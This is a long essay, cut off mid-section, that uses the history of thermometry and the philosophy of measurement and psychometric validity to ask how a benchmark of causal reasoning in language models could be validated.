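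Cavendish and De Luc still disagreed about what they had fixed. The NYU notes quote an unpublished paper of 1777 in which Cavendish identifies the boiling point with the temperature of the steam in a closed vessel. Water that touches steam or air turns to steam as soon as it gets slightly hotter than that, but water that touches neither can get much hotter, up to what De Luc called the "heat of ebullition". De Luc objected in letters. Scientists explained the effect only later, by the places on a surface where bubbles can start. They therefore had a usable fixed point before they knew why it was fixed, and to get it they had to define "boiling point" more exactly.

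### Mixing hot and cold water

De Luc's mixtures were an attempt to fill in the scale between the two fixed points. If a mass m₁ of water at temperature T₁ meets a mass m₂ at T₂, and no heat escapes, the mixture should settle at

T = (m₁T₁ + m₂T₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

De Luc could calculate the temperature T of a mixture without trusting any thermometer in between, and then see which liquid agreed with the calculation. The NYU notes give his results for a mixture calculated to be at 40.0 on his scale, where water boils 80 degrees above melting ice. Mercury showed 38.6, olive oil 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. De Luc wrote that nature had surely given us mercury for making thermometers. But mercury did not fall quite uniformly, since for each five-degree drop in the calculated temperature, the column fell 5.3 divisions near boiling and only 4.6 near freezing.

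The formula requires that water need the same amount of heat for every degree. Physicists of the next generation had theories on which it does not, and these theories implied opposite corrections to the calculated temperature. They thought of heat as a fluid, caloric, that bodies can hold. John Dalton argued in 1808 that water shrinks slightly when hot and cold portions mix, that shrunken water can hold less caloric, and that the mixture must therefore be hotter than De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy's account of 1803 implied that it must be cooler. If Haüy was right, the true temperature might have been 38.6, in which case a mercury thermometer would be exactly right at that point, or 33.7, in which case an alcohol thermometer would be.

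Physicists later abandoned caloric, but Dalton's complaint didn't depend on it. De Luc had replaced an untested assumption about mercury with another untested assumption about water, so his method could correct the choice of liquid only for someone who accepted the new assumption.

### Regnault's test

The French physicist Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, set aside the question of which thermometer was right. He required only that thermometers of one type agree with each other in the same situation, even if they differed in the details of their construction, and he called this comparability. Mercury thermometers failed this test. The table shows how many degrees Celsius mercury thermometers made with four kinds of glass read above or below an air thermometer, whose reading is in the first column.

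| Air | Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Ordinary glass | Green glass | Swedish glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | +0.40 | −0.20 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| 200 | +1.25 | −0.30 | +0.80 | +0.50 |
| 250 | +3.00 | +0.05 | +1.85 | +1.44 |
| 300 | +5.72 | +1.08 | – | – |
| 350 | +10.50 | +4.00 | – | – |

The glass matters because it expands too, so the column shows only how much more the mercury expands than its container. The four thermometers agree at 100 degrees because their makers had marked them there. At 350, the two that remain differ by 6.5 degrees. The ordinary-glass thermometer stays within 0.3 degrees of the air thermometer up to 250, so an experimenter with only those two instruments who stopped at 250 would have thought that each confirmed the other.

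Air thermometers did far better. Regnault filled one with air at a pressure of 763 millimetres of mercury and another at 583, and their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees up to about 340 degrees. He concluded that the air thermometer was the only one he could use with confidence above 100 degrees. As Granados Mateo points out, he had shown that it was more consistent than its rivals, not that it was correct.

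Regnault's test assumes that a real physical property cannot have more than one value in a given situation. Chang calls this the principle of single value, and thinks that neither logic nor experience can justify it. In the three buckets example, the same principle ruled out both hands being right. Chang describes the general method as overdetermination, which means working out a quantity in more than one way from the same assumptions and seeing whether the answers agree. De Luc had used this method too, but he also had to assume that heat is conserved and that the heat capacity of water is constant. Regnault assumed almost nothing beyond the principle of single value.

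The drawback was that his test might not identify a thermometer to use. If no type of thermometer had been comparable, he would have had none to choose. If thermometers of the same type had agreed with each other but several such types had disagreed, he could not have chosen among those types. The danger was real, because a thermometer filled with what the notes call sulfuric acid gas read 317.7 where an air thermometer read 320.7.

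Regnault's apparatus also involved a circularity. He used mercury thermometers, which he had just discredited, to find the temperature of the air in the thin tubes of his air thermometers. Chang defends him on the grounds that the tubes held little air, so an error in its temperature hardly affected the result, and that they stayed fairly cool, in a range where mercury and air thermometers agree well. He adds that the test was whether the final readings matched, however Regnault had arrived at them.

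### A scale that belongs to no substance

The Scottish physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, was dissatisfied with a scale that rested on the behaviour of air. He wanted a definition of temperature that mentioned no particular substance, and he found one in the theory of heat engines. By his definition of 1854, two temperatures stand in the same ratio as the heat that a perfect engine takes in at one and gives out at the other:

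T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

Nobody can build a perfect engine, so the definition alone gave no way to measure temperature. Thomson argued that a gas thermometer would show absolute temperature if its gas were ideal, meaning that it obeyed pV = nRT exactly, but real gases don't. To find out how far real gases depart from this law, he and James Joule forced gases through a porous plug and measured how much they cooled, since an ideal gas would not cool. But they had to measure the cooling with a thermometer, the kind of instrument the experiment was meant to correct.

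This circularity causes little error because the measured cooling is small. Air cools by roughly a quarter of a degree for each atmosphere of pressure it loses. If the thermometer's degrees were 1 percent too large, the measured cooling would be wrong by about 0.0025 degrees, and the small correction calculated from it would be wrong by about 1 percent. Hugh Callendar and Henry Le Chatelier later developed this into a procedure in which they treated the uncorrected gas readings as if they were absolute temperatures, calculated the corrections, and then repeated the calculation with the corrected temperatures.

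The corrections for air turned out to be small. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, a paper from the period, credits Joule and Thomson with showing that Regnault's air thermometers agree in practice with the thermodynamic scale. The first international temperature scale, adopted in 1889, relied on a hydrogen thermometer. Regnault had chosen gas thermometers without any theory of heat, and a later theory supported his choice.

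The support is a little weaker than it sounds, because Thomson had a choice of definitions. In 1848 he had proposed one on which a perfect engine gets the same work from a unit of heat for each degree that the heat descends. That definition doesn't refer to a particular substance either, but its scale is the logarithm of the 1854 scale. If both scales put water's freezing point at 0 and its boiling point at 100, a bath that reads 50 on an air thermometer would be at about 54 on the 1848 scale. The theory of engines therefore left open the same kind of choice as the one between C and e^C for benchmark indices. The 1854 definition had the advantage of agreeing with the thermometers people already used.

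### Epistemic iteration

Chang calls the whole process epistemic iteration. People start from an imperfect standard and use its results to refine or replace it. According to the NYU notes, he distinguishes two kinds of progress. In enrichment, the old system stays in place and gains something. Thermometers added numbers to the order that thermoscopes gave, and new standards extended the scale to extreme heat and cold. In self-correction, an inquiry that relies on the old system ends up revising that system. Chang's example is that he can see the scratches on his glasses only by looking through them. People corrected touch with thermoscopes that they had accepted on the evidence of touch, and Regnault found the faults of mercury thermometers by comparing them with one another.

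A small case from the notes shows when this can succeed. Fahrenheit wanted to know the temperature at which a mixture of two fluids settles, but the vessel spoiled the result by being too warm or too cold itself. The remedy would be to bring the vessel to the temperature of the mixture beforehand, which is the very thing one wants to find out. Chang suggests guessing halfway between the two fluids, measuring the mixture, bringing the vessel to that temperature and starting again. Suppose that the fluids alone would settle at 30 degrees, that the halfway point is 45, and that the vessel has a tenth of the fluids' heat capacity. The mixtures then come out at 31.4, 30.1 and 30.01. If k is the vessel's heat capacity divided by that of the fluids, each round multiplies the error by

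k / (1 + k)

which here is 1/11. A mistake in the starting point comes back smaller than it went in. The same is true of the air in Regnault's tubes and of Joule and Thomson's plug.

Feeding results back into an instrument does not always correct its errors. If the group with the invented test of causal reasoning dropped every question that its top scorer, model C, gets wrong, any mistake in the old ranking would remain at least as large as before. A stable result can also still contain errors. The procedure with Fahrenheit's vessel would converge just as well with an alcohol thermometer as with a mercury one, but on a different number.

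Chang admits that his idea is looser than the mathematical iteration that inspired it. A mathematician applies the same rule at every step, but no rule leads from an unnumbered thermoscope to a numbered thermometer, and he says something more precise is needed here. He is also a pluralist who holds that one tradition can develop in several directions. But he does ask that researchers respect the standard they start from at each step, even if they go on to change it. Tal's modern example is Coordinated Universal Time, the atomic scale by which the world sets its clocks. Its designers were careful to keep it compatible with the older astronomical scales while making it much less uncertain. Tal argues that a conventionalist would have to see an abrupt change of usage here, although the history looks gradual and cumulative.

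### Two places to stand

Van Fraassen reaches a similar position by distinguishing two standpoints from which to judge what an instrument measures. The view from above uses present-day theory. Physicists now know that the heat needed to warm water by a degree varies by only about 1 percent between freezing and boiling, so De Luc's formula was nearly right and he had better grounds for his ranking of the liquids than he could show. The view from within uses the evidence people had at the time, and on that evidence Dalton's complaint was reasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, van Fraassen holds that the circle is harmless from either standpoint, because from both one can see theory and instruments coming to fit each other better. It appears vicious only to someone who demands a starting point without presuppositions.

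His 2012 paper *Modeling and Measurement* illustrates this with an apparatus designed by Galileo. A cylinder full of water stands upside down, closed by a piston with a bucket hanging from it, and the experimenter pours sand into the bucket until the piston comes away from the water. Galileo took the weight at that moment to measure the force of the vacuum, meaning nature's resistance to empty space. Later physicists said that the air outside had been holding the piston up, and that the same weight measures air pressure. Their evidence included an experiment in 1648, when Blaise Pascal's brother-in-law carried a mercury barometer up a mountain and found that the column stood lower at the top, as one would expect if the weight of the air above supports it.

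The sand weighs the same on both accounts, but what its weight measures depends on the theory. For van Fraassen, a procedure counts as measurement only if it coheres with the theory. The theory that contains the quantity must describe the apparatus as something whose final state depends on the value of that quantity. The group with the causal reasoning test currently has only a definition and a hunch. It would need an account of language models on which the answer to the barometer question depends on causal reasoning and not on memory.

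Coherence in this sense is easy to achieve. Galileo's theory, for example, described his own apparatus perfectly well. Van Fraassen therefore also requires concordance, a condition he takes from the mathematician Hermann Weyl, which means that every way of determining a quantity that the theory allows must give the same result. His example in *Let's Take the Metaphysical Bull by the Horns* is the air intake of a car engine. One kind of sensor measures airflow through the cooling of a hot wire, and another through the movement of a small vane. A model of the gas connects the two, so anyone can check whether their signals are consistent, even if both are imprecise.

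### Coherent and wrong

A set of beliefs and instruments can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. In 1733 Johann Georg Gmelin took mercury thermometers to Siberia, where the cold froze the mercury. He believed that mercury cannot freeze, so he took the readings at face value and recorded temperatures that were consistent with his belief and his instrument but far too low.

Chang replies that even if truth is scientists' ultimate aim, they can't use it as a test, because nobody can compare a theory directly with the truth. They can tell whether a new standard is more consistent or more precise than the last, or works over a wider range, and he counts these gains as progress. He doesn't claim that iteration always succeeds. He calls alchemy a glorious dead end, and says thermometry had dead ends too. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by the shrinkage of clay,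 but others rejected his scale because its temperatures were much too high. When psychiatrists worried that their diagnostic categories might be settling on something stable but not the best available, Chang told them that stability still has some value.

Van Fraassen replies that a theory determines which operations count as measurements of a quantity, but not what the instruments will show, so whether the results agree is a matter of fact. In classical physics, the duration of a rocket's flight is the same for every good clock. But if light has the same speed for all observers, as Einstein assumed, clocks in relative motion will give different durations. Van Fraassen concludes that the classical quantity does not exist. Physicists could not save it by redefining terms, because classical physics required the clocks to agree.

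These replies refute the charge that anyone can make any system coherent by being stubborn enough, but instruments may still agree only because nobody has tested them under conditions where they would disagree. Clocks agreed about duration for centuries because nobody had compared clocks moving very fast relative to each other, and the mercury thermometer in ordinary glass agreed with the air thermometer until Regnault compared them above 250 degrees. Agreement is evidence only over the range, and against the errors, that somebody has tested. Chang and van Fraassen can accept this, though a realist will also want to claim that temperature itself produces the agreement.

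### What thermometry had in its favour

The thermometer was a success, and looking only at successes can make a method seem more reliable than it is. *My Number 1 Epistemology Book Recommendation*, an admiring post about Chang's book on the forum LessWrong, warns that the book will not teach readers to notice when helpful regularities are missing, because the people who studied temperature had most of the big ones. Tal doubts that iteration can stabilise well-being questionnaires as it did physical standards, partly because defining well-being involves ethical judgements. Causal reasoning depends less on ethics, but a benchmark for it may still lack things that thermometer makers could rely on, four of which someone could check for.

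Thermometer makers had stable objects to measure, since a bath can be returned to the same state and does not learn from being measured. To check whether model C is also stable under the invented test, the group could run one version of it with the same harness several months apart and see whether the scores differ by more than those from repeated runs on one day. The group could then write new questions to the same specification. If C does well on the old questions and badly on the new ones, it has probably encountered the old ones before. The group should also score subjects separately, because a model might reason well about weather and badly about medicine. The principle of single value, which nobody doubts for a well-stirred bath, would then fail for "causal reasoning" as a whole.

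Early thermometer makers had reproducible fixed points. Anyone with ice, a pot and the Royal Society's instructions could produce the same two temperatures without a calibrated thermometer. Epoch AI's scale sets GPT-5 at 150, so it depends on one particular model rather than a procedure anyone can repeat, and it can be checked against that model only while the model remains available. A benchmark would have a comparable fixed point if a second laboratory could follow written instructions and produce something that gets the same score. Random guessing meets this condition and marks the bottom of the scores, but models with quite different abilities may all score no better than chance.

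Researchers who studied temperature had instruments that worked on different principles. Regnault first compared thermometers of the same type, and benchmark authors can do the same by having two teams write separate tests from one specification. The two tests should rank and space the models alike. This should hold even for models much stronger than any that existed when the teams wrote the questions, since Regnault's mercury thermometers disagreed outside the range in which their makers had marked them. The benchmark authors then need a test whose errors would have different causes. Two multiple-choice exams in English, run with the same harness, can share sources of error, as can two mercury thermometers made of the same glass.

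Thermometer makers eventually had a theory that explained what temperature does besides moving a column and predicted how large an instrument's errors should be. A theory of causal reasoning in language models would let the group publish predictions before running a test, such as how far each model's score should fall if every question required one more step of intervention, or how many points model A loses through bad formatting. Thermometer makers worked without such a theory for about two centuries, but they could not have done so without fixed points such as melting ice. A benchmark that has no fixed points, or whose models keep changing, therefore has a more serious problem than one that only lacks a theory.

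## The view that a valid test must respond to something real

Realists about measurement accept that scientists judge instruments partly by how well they agree. But they think two thermometers that work on different principles give the same reading in the same bath because both respond to its temperature, which would have been the same if neither thermometer had been built.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several related arguments for realism. Scientists try to reduce errors and improve on old procedures, which makes sense if an error is the difference between a reading and a true value. Realism also explains why particular instruments are reliable. For example, if a given current in a wire tends to move an ammeter's needle by a given angle, a different current would have produced a different reading.

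Running more trials does not remove such an error. For a benchmark, the corresponding error is the difference between the causal reasoning ability inferred from a model's score and the model's actual ability.

The argument from error shows that scientists talk like realists, but not that they are right. Chang's answer about truth applies here too, since scientists cannot use closeness to a true value as a test. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, accepts this answer and defends realism without relying on accuracy.

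### Convergence and precision

The loops in Isaac's title are of two kinds. In the first, theories and instruments reshape each other over decades, as they did in thermometry. In the second, scientists use theoretical models to correct the reading from a single modern measurement before they report a value. Isaac accepts that both occur but denies that they make the results depend entirely on human interests.

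His main example is Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard quantity of a substance called a mole. Jean Perrin estimated it from Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid. Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching charged oil drops move through air. Since physicists already knew the total charge of a mole of electrons, he could divide one number by the other:

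96,500 coulombs / (1.60 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs) ≈ 6.0 × 10²³

Perrin measured Avogadro's number using Brownian motion, which was only a source of noise in Millikan's measurement. Other physicists obtained similar values from the light of hot bodies and from the blue of the sky. All these methods assume that matter consists of particles, so their agreement can't independently establish that it does. But none of them assumes the value of the number, and Isaac concludes that their agreement is direct evidence of something fixed in the world, even if the theories behind the methods are later abandoned.

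He makes a similar argument from precision, meaning how closely repeated measurements agree. When guinea pigs do not fit the category of rodents, biologists can redraw the category. Someone who has agreed to report numbers has less freedom, because the difference between 98 and 101 is already fixed. If thermometers give those two readings in two vessels of boiling water, no new definition of "boiling" will bring the readings closer together. The investigators have to find conditions under which water boils at a more consistent temperature, and such conditions may not exist. By 2014 physicists had measured Avogadro's number to nine or more significant figures, which they could not have done by agreeing to be consistent.

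Tal argued that agreement among the atomic clocks behind Coordinated Universal Time shows a regularity in the clocks, not in nature. Isaac replies that metrologists also check the clocks against caesium atoms, and that nobody can stipulate that clocks keep pace with each other. In his view, which he calls fixed-point realism, successful measurement reveals stable points, such as the boiling point of water and the freezing point of oxygen, and the pattern of distances between them. It does not establish which theory of those points is true.

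Van Fraassen could accept much of this, since he also holds that agreement between instruments is a matter of fact. They still disagree about the distances between fixed points, where Isaac claims too much. Thomson's two definitions of absolute temperature give different distances between the same fixed points, yet readings that cluster tightly on one scale also cluster tightly on the other, and methods that agree on one agree on the other. Convergence and precision are therefore evidence that the points are stable and come in a certain order, but something else has to determine how far apart they are.

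This argument gives limited help to a group with a new benchmark. Isaac excludes procedures that only put things in order, so his argument doesn't help a group that claims only to rank its models. A test can also be precise without being accurate, as when a water thermometer repeats the same wrong reading a thousand times. Agreement between tests that rely on different assumptions is better evidence, but it would still leave open whether the stable quantity behind the scores should be called "causal reasoning".

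### Borsboom's two conditions

Psychologists have long argued about when a test deserves the name of the attribute it claims to measure. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, gave a short answer. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if

1. the attribute exists, and
2. variations in the attribute causally produce variation in the test's outcomes.

Neither condition involves evidence. In an earlier paper, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh (2003) separate what it means for a test to be valid from how anyone can know that it is, how to investigate its validity, and when people should use its scores. They complain that psychologists had written a great deal about the other three and little about the first. By their definition, a test can be valid even if nobody has shown that it is, just as a thermometer can be accurate before anyone has checked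 it.

The second condition rules out the general knowledge quiz that happens to rank models correctly, because differences in causal reasoning do not produce the differences in quiz scores. The invented test itself would fail the first condition if reasoning about weather and reasoning about medicine were unrelated skills with no common attribute behind them. Its average score would then summarize several skills without measuring any of them.

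Borsboom and colleagues conclude that researchers should study the processes by which an attribute affects test scores, rather than how it relates to other attributes. This advice contradicts the programme psychologists had followed, at least officially, for half a century.

### Cronbach and Meehl's network

The programme began with a committee of the American Psychological Association, which worked from 1950 to 1954 to decide what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. The answer was fairly clear for some tests. An employer who wants to know whether a test with wooden blocks predicts good work can compare scores with later performance. But many tests are meant to measure things like anxiety, for which there is no such criterion. A psychologist might compare the scores with psychiatrists' ratings, but those ratings would need checking too, and so would whatever was used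 to check them. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed a way out of this regress, which they called "infinite frustration", a phrase borrowed from another writer.

The difficulty is the problem of coordination in a different discipline. *The experimental psychology behind coordination* (Padovani, 2026) describes the two problems as closely analogous and traces Reichenbach's idea of coordination partly to his early interest in experimental psychology. Half a century before Chang's book, Cronbach and Meehl gave the example of the thermometer replacing touch and noted that intelligence tests had a similar history. Psychologists first trusted Alfred Binet's scale because it tended to agree with teachers' judgements. By 1955, if a child scored 135 and three teachers called him stupid, psychologists looked for what was distorting the teachers' judgement.

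Cronbach and Meehl replaced the missing criterion with a nomological network, a set of stated laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. The laws may be statistical, and some may connect only constructs, but at least some must lead to observations. A construct has no meaning apart from its place in the network, so researchers will be able to say exactly what anxiety is only when they know all the laws about it.

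One of their examples is a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further results help to decide between the two. The test correlates 0.45 with how tense a student's fraternity brothers think he is, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. It hardly correlates with social class or career aims, whereas one would expect a test of ambition to correlate with both. In current terms, the correlation with the established scale is convergent evidence, and the near-zero correlations are discriminant evidence.

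Sometimes a network also gives a range for how much of a test's variance comes from the construct. Suppose psychologists define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of the correlation is the share of variance that the two tests have in common, so at least 16 percent of the variance in the creativity test has nothing to do with creativity. If the creativity test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that calls for creativity, at least 36 percent of its variance seems to come from creativity. The share that comes from creativity would then lie between 36 and 84 percent. The lower limit is tentative, because the laboratory task and the creativity test might also have something else in common.

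Predictions about very different kinds of behaviour count most. Cronbach and Meehl describe a personality scale on which Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored higher than other hunters. Professional actors also scored high, as clinicians who knew the scale would have predicted. The trait behind the scale is not defined by either behaviour. If a single idea about the trait predicts both results, it is harder to find a rival idea that predicts them equally well.

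### When a prediction fails

Cronbach and Meehl allow for three explanations when a prediction fails. The test may not measure the construct, the network may contain a false law, or the experiment may not have tested the prediction properly. A researcher cannot tell from the data alone which explanation is right. A researcher who changes the theory must test the new version on fresh data, because it may only fit the peculiarities of the first sample. Practitioners have less freedom, and should not use a test to make final decisions about anyone until its predictions agree with the best available theory.

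For the invented test of causal reasoning, a small network might contain four laws:

1. A model's score rises with its causal reasoning, but also with its memory of similar questions and its ability to follow the answer format.
2. Changing the mechanism described in a question can change the right answer without changing how much causal reasoning the question requires.
3. Models that are better at causal reasoning are better at planning, because planning involves predicting the effects of actions.
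4. Among models with similar training, causal reasoning has little to do with how well they recall dates.

The first two laws yield a prediction that could fail. The group rewrites its questions so that the usual answers become wrong. In the new barometer question, for example, the needle is wired to a machine that seeds clouds, so pushing it down does make a storm more likely. Model C leads model A by 61 points on the original test. That lead should be about as large on the new questions if it comes from causal reasoning, but should shrink if it comes from memory, because remembered answers no longer help.

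Suppose that C falls from 88 to 45 percent and A only from 27 to 25, so that C's lead shrinks to 20 points. The most obvious of three possible explanations is that the original test mostly measured memory. Another is that the second law is false, because models may find it harder to reason about unfamiliar mechanisms than about familiar ones, as people often do. The third is that the strange wording confused C before it did any reasoning. The group can check the third by asking the models to repeat what the needle is wired to. If C can do that but still gives the usual answer about storms, the wording is an unlikely explanation. To separate the other two explanations, the group would need further questions about unfamiliar mechanisms that do not reverse any well-known answer.

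### Validating a use instead of a test

Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, moved the discussion from tests to what people conclude from them. On this inferential account, people validate an interpretation or use of a test's scores rather than the test itself, and a more ambitious claim needs more evidence. Cronbach and Meehl had made a similar remark in 1955, that one validates "only a principle for making inferences", but Messick and Kane built an account around it. Messick held that the consequences of using a test bear on its validity. Kane asked test makers to write out each step from score to decision, along with the assumptions behind it.

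A hospital that wants to use model C to analyse patient records might reason in three steps. It infers from C's score of 88 percent on 400 questions that C would get about 88 percent on more questions by the same authors, then that C is good at causal reasoning, and finally that C will draw sound conclusions from the hospital's records. More questions of the same kind would test the first step but not the last. The hospital could also skip the middle step and test C directly on a sample of its own records. On Kane's account that would be legitimate, although it would not show that anyone had measured causal reasoning.

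### The case for networks in AI

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares these accounts as foundations for language model benchmarks and prefers Cronbach and Meehl's. He argues from how people use words like "reasoning". Someone who hears that a person reasons well expects them to cope with a complicated legal case and to have a decent memory. People carry these expectations over to models, so he concludes that a benchmark's authors should either show that the expectations hold or stop using the word.

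Freiesleben objects that Borsboom's account requires the capability to exist, and he finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning instead of merely behaving as if it did. Researchers who study the internal mechanisms of language models have traced some narrow behaviours, such as adding numbers or recalling facts about Paris, but not anything as broad as reasoning. A realist could define a capability as a pattern of behaviour, but would then lose the causal part of the account, because doing well on one set of tasks does not cause a model to do well on another. Freiesleben's complaint about Messick and Kane is that they explain how to defend a conclusion about reasoning but offer little help in saying what reasoning is. Kane himself grants that theoretical constructs typically need a network.

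Freiesleben's example is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists derived largely from correlations between people's test scores. It has narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory in the middle, and a single general factor at the top. He would have researchers adopt such a network before writing any questions and then build a benchmark for each task. Two benchmarks for the same task should agree. The reasoning score would be a weighted average of the task scores. Researchers would then check whether, across models, this score correlates with working memory, as the theory predicts, and not with emotional intelligence, which the theory treats as independent. If the results conflict with the theory, they would revise the benchmarks or the network. He thinks they should often doubt the benchmarks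 first, because machine learning researchers have little experience in validating them.

The proposal would improve on a definition and a hunch, but two parts of the argument are doubtful. One is the order in which researchers should suspect the benchmarks and the theory. Some studies suggest that models reason very well but have poor working memory, which would be odd in a person. If researchers respond by changing the benchmarks until the two abilities correlate as they usually do in humans, they will have built the human pattern into the benchmarks and can no longer find out whether models have it. Freiesleben does say that a network for models may end up different from the human one. Cronbach and Meehl's demand for new data after every revision would help if researchers applied it to revised benchmarks as well as revised theories.

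In arguing against realism, he also asks too much of the realist. Regnault could find out that air thermometers respond consistently to heat without knowing what heat is, and researchers can likewise show that changes in a model's reasoning change its score without finding a reasoning circuit inside it. Developers can run experiments that psychologists cannot, such as training one copy of a model on causal problems that look nothing like the test, training another on the same amount of unrelated text, and comparing their scores. Cronbach and Meehl considered this kind of evidence more powerful than simple retesting, but they knew its main weakness, which is that coaching can raise a pupil's test score without improving his schoolwork. A higher score is evidence for the test only when his schoolwork improves too, and is otherwise evidence against it. The trained copy should therefore also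 do better on causal problems outside the test.

Borsboom objects to networks because correlations are not enough, however large. Freiesleben replies that if causal structures exist, they will produce systematic correlations, so a network that fits the data has passed at least a necessary check. This is right as a rule of thumb, but Cronbach and Meehl mention an exception in which two tests of the same construct barely correlate because a second attribute raises scores on one and lowers them on the other. A tendency to give long answers could weaken the correlation between two benchmarks in this way if one rewards detail and the other penalises it. The most useful laws in a network are therefore the ones that predict what happens when someone changes the questions or the model. These laws also come closest to what Borsboom wants researchers to study.

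### Sound studies that do not add up

Even a benchmark that measures causal reasoning perfectly might tell the hospital very little. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that two conclusions can each have good support without jointly supporting the larger conclusion that people draw from them. If C₁ is an inference from a score to some further claim, and C₂ is an inference from that claim to a decision, then

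Warr(C₁) and Warr(C₂) do not imply Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

where "Warr" means that an inference has enough support for its intended use, and C₂ ∘ C₁ means making the first inference and then the second.

Suppose that one study finds that a model gets 10 percent of medical questions wrong, and another finds that doctors who review AI answers catch 80 percent of the mistakes. Even if both studies are correct, they imply that 2 percent of answers will be wrong when they reach patients only if both concern similar mistakes. If the doctors in the second study were looking for crude mistakes that the researchers had planted, they may catch only 30 percent of this model's more plausible ones, and then 7 percent of answers will reach patients with a mistake. Reynolds therefore proposes comparing the end of each inference with the start of the next on five points: what people tested, on which population, under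 which conditions, with which outcome and over which period. Where the two differ, somebody has to supply the missing evidence.

People can miss the difference when they use the same word for both. Makers of AI tools for legal research advertised them as free of invented material because of how they were built, but a later evaluation found such material in answers to more than 17 percent of queries. Reynolds relates the problem to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds. Every emerald that anyone has examined fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, but also the hypothesis that they are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Likewise, model C's 352 correct answers fit "good at causal reasoning", "good at causal questions with familiar answers" and many other descriptions. These descriptions differ only on questions that nobody has asked yet, and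 writing more questions in the same style won't show which one is right.

Reynolds does not reject networks, and says that anyone who attributes reasoning to a model needs whatever theory that claim requires. He argues against Freiesleben that a network for a base model does not show that the same laws still hold once a company has added a search engine and human reviewers. He concedes that Kane's framework already has room for all the assumptions he wants people to check. He adds a procedure for finding those assumptions when different organisations have carried out the studies, as is usual with AI.

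### Where the laws would come from

A critic can object that all this requires laws, and that no accepted theory of model capabilities provides any. Cronbach and Meehl expected early networks to be sparse and vague, and thought that even a vague network gives a construct whatever meaning it has. But they also held that researchers can't validate a test publicly unless its users accept roughly the same network. Bean and colleagues judged nearly half of the definitions in benchmark papers to be contested, so many benchmarks don't meet that condition. A group can still state its own network clearly enough for a critic to reject a particular law, which is better than arguing about the word "reasoning".

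Psychology gives little reason to expect the rest to follow quickly. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with a network, so the validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown. But Freiesleben points out that benchmark authors have one advantage, because they can easily run the same models on dozens of benchmarks, while psychologists struggle to get the same people to sit dozens of tests.

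In *The Problem of Coordination and the Pursuit of Structural Constraints in Psychology*, Kellen and colleagues (2021) draw on Meehl's later criticism of his field to argue that psychology has progressed slowly partly because psychologists have not acknowledged the problem of coordination. Using thermometry as an example, they say the main challenge is to specify the function that relates the unobserved quantity to the observations.

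Most networks leave that function out. "Models that are better at causal reasoning are better at planning" remains true if we stretch the scale of causal reasoning in one place and squeeze it in another, as long as the order stays the same. A network made of such laws can support the claim that a score reflects causal reasoning, and perhaps that it ranks models correctly, but it can't show that model C's lead over model B is larger than B's lead over model A.

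### Whether there is a quantity to measure

The psychologist Joel Michell goes further and doubts that there are any such gaps to measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he is a realist who holds that numbers are ratios between quantities and that measuring means discovering those ratios. On this view, an attribute must have a quantitative structure before anyone can measure it. Michell charges that psychologists have assumed that attributes like intelligence have this structure, and have adopted a loose definition of measurement that hides the lack of any serious test.

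Borsboom and Mellenbergh answered that psychologists do test the assumption, though indirectly. When they fit a statistical model such as the Rasch model, they start from the hypothesis that ability is a quantity, and the hypothesis can fail because the model may not fit the answers. What is at stake is whether ability and difficulty combine by simple subtraction, which they might not do on any scale. Suppose that the invented test contains equal numbers of questions that require one, two and three steps of reasoning, and that the models get these percentages right:

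| Model | One step | Two steps | Three steps | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 5 | 0 | 27 |
| B | 80 | 45 | 25 | 50 |
| C | 100 | 98 | 66 | 88 |

C does better with two steps than B does with one. If the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty, C's ability must exceed B's by more than the difference in difficulty between one step and two. B also does better with three steps than A does with two, so B's ability must exceed A's by more than the difference in difficulty between two steps and three. Together, these imply that C should do better with three steps than A does with one, but C scores 66% and A scores 76%. Changing the link function cannot fix this, because the argument uses only the order of the percentages. Unless the figures are due to chance, subtracting difficulty from a single ability score for each model cannot explain them, even though the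 three models rank in the same order in every column.

The assumption can therefore be tested, and Michell's charge is fair only against people who never run the test, or who delete badly fitting questions until the rest pass. The group could run it by sorting questions it has already written, and a failure would be a reason to report separate scores. A pass would show less than Borsboom and Mellenbergh's answer may suggest. It would support the existence of a scale on which difficulty can be subtracted from ability, but it would not show whether to use that scale or its exponential, on which the gaps between the models have different relative sizes.

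## What agreement between benchmarks shows

The group that invented a test of causal reasoning has one easily obtained piece of evidence, a correlation between its scores and scores on older tests. Bridgman let two procedures share a name as long as their results agree, so he would consider a high correlation nearly all the evidence the group needs. Chang would use the older tests as a provisional standard and treat agreement as a good start, though it can't reveal errors that the old and new tests share. Borsboom would think the correlation shows little, because scores can correlate when both tests measure something other than causal reasoning.

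### Skills and formats

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske devised a way to detect tests that agree only because they share a method. Researchers measure at least two attributes, each by at least two methods, and list the correlation between every pair of tests in a multitrait-multimethod table.

Suppose that a model's score on the new test is the sum of three independent parts:

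score = S + F + e

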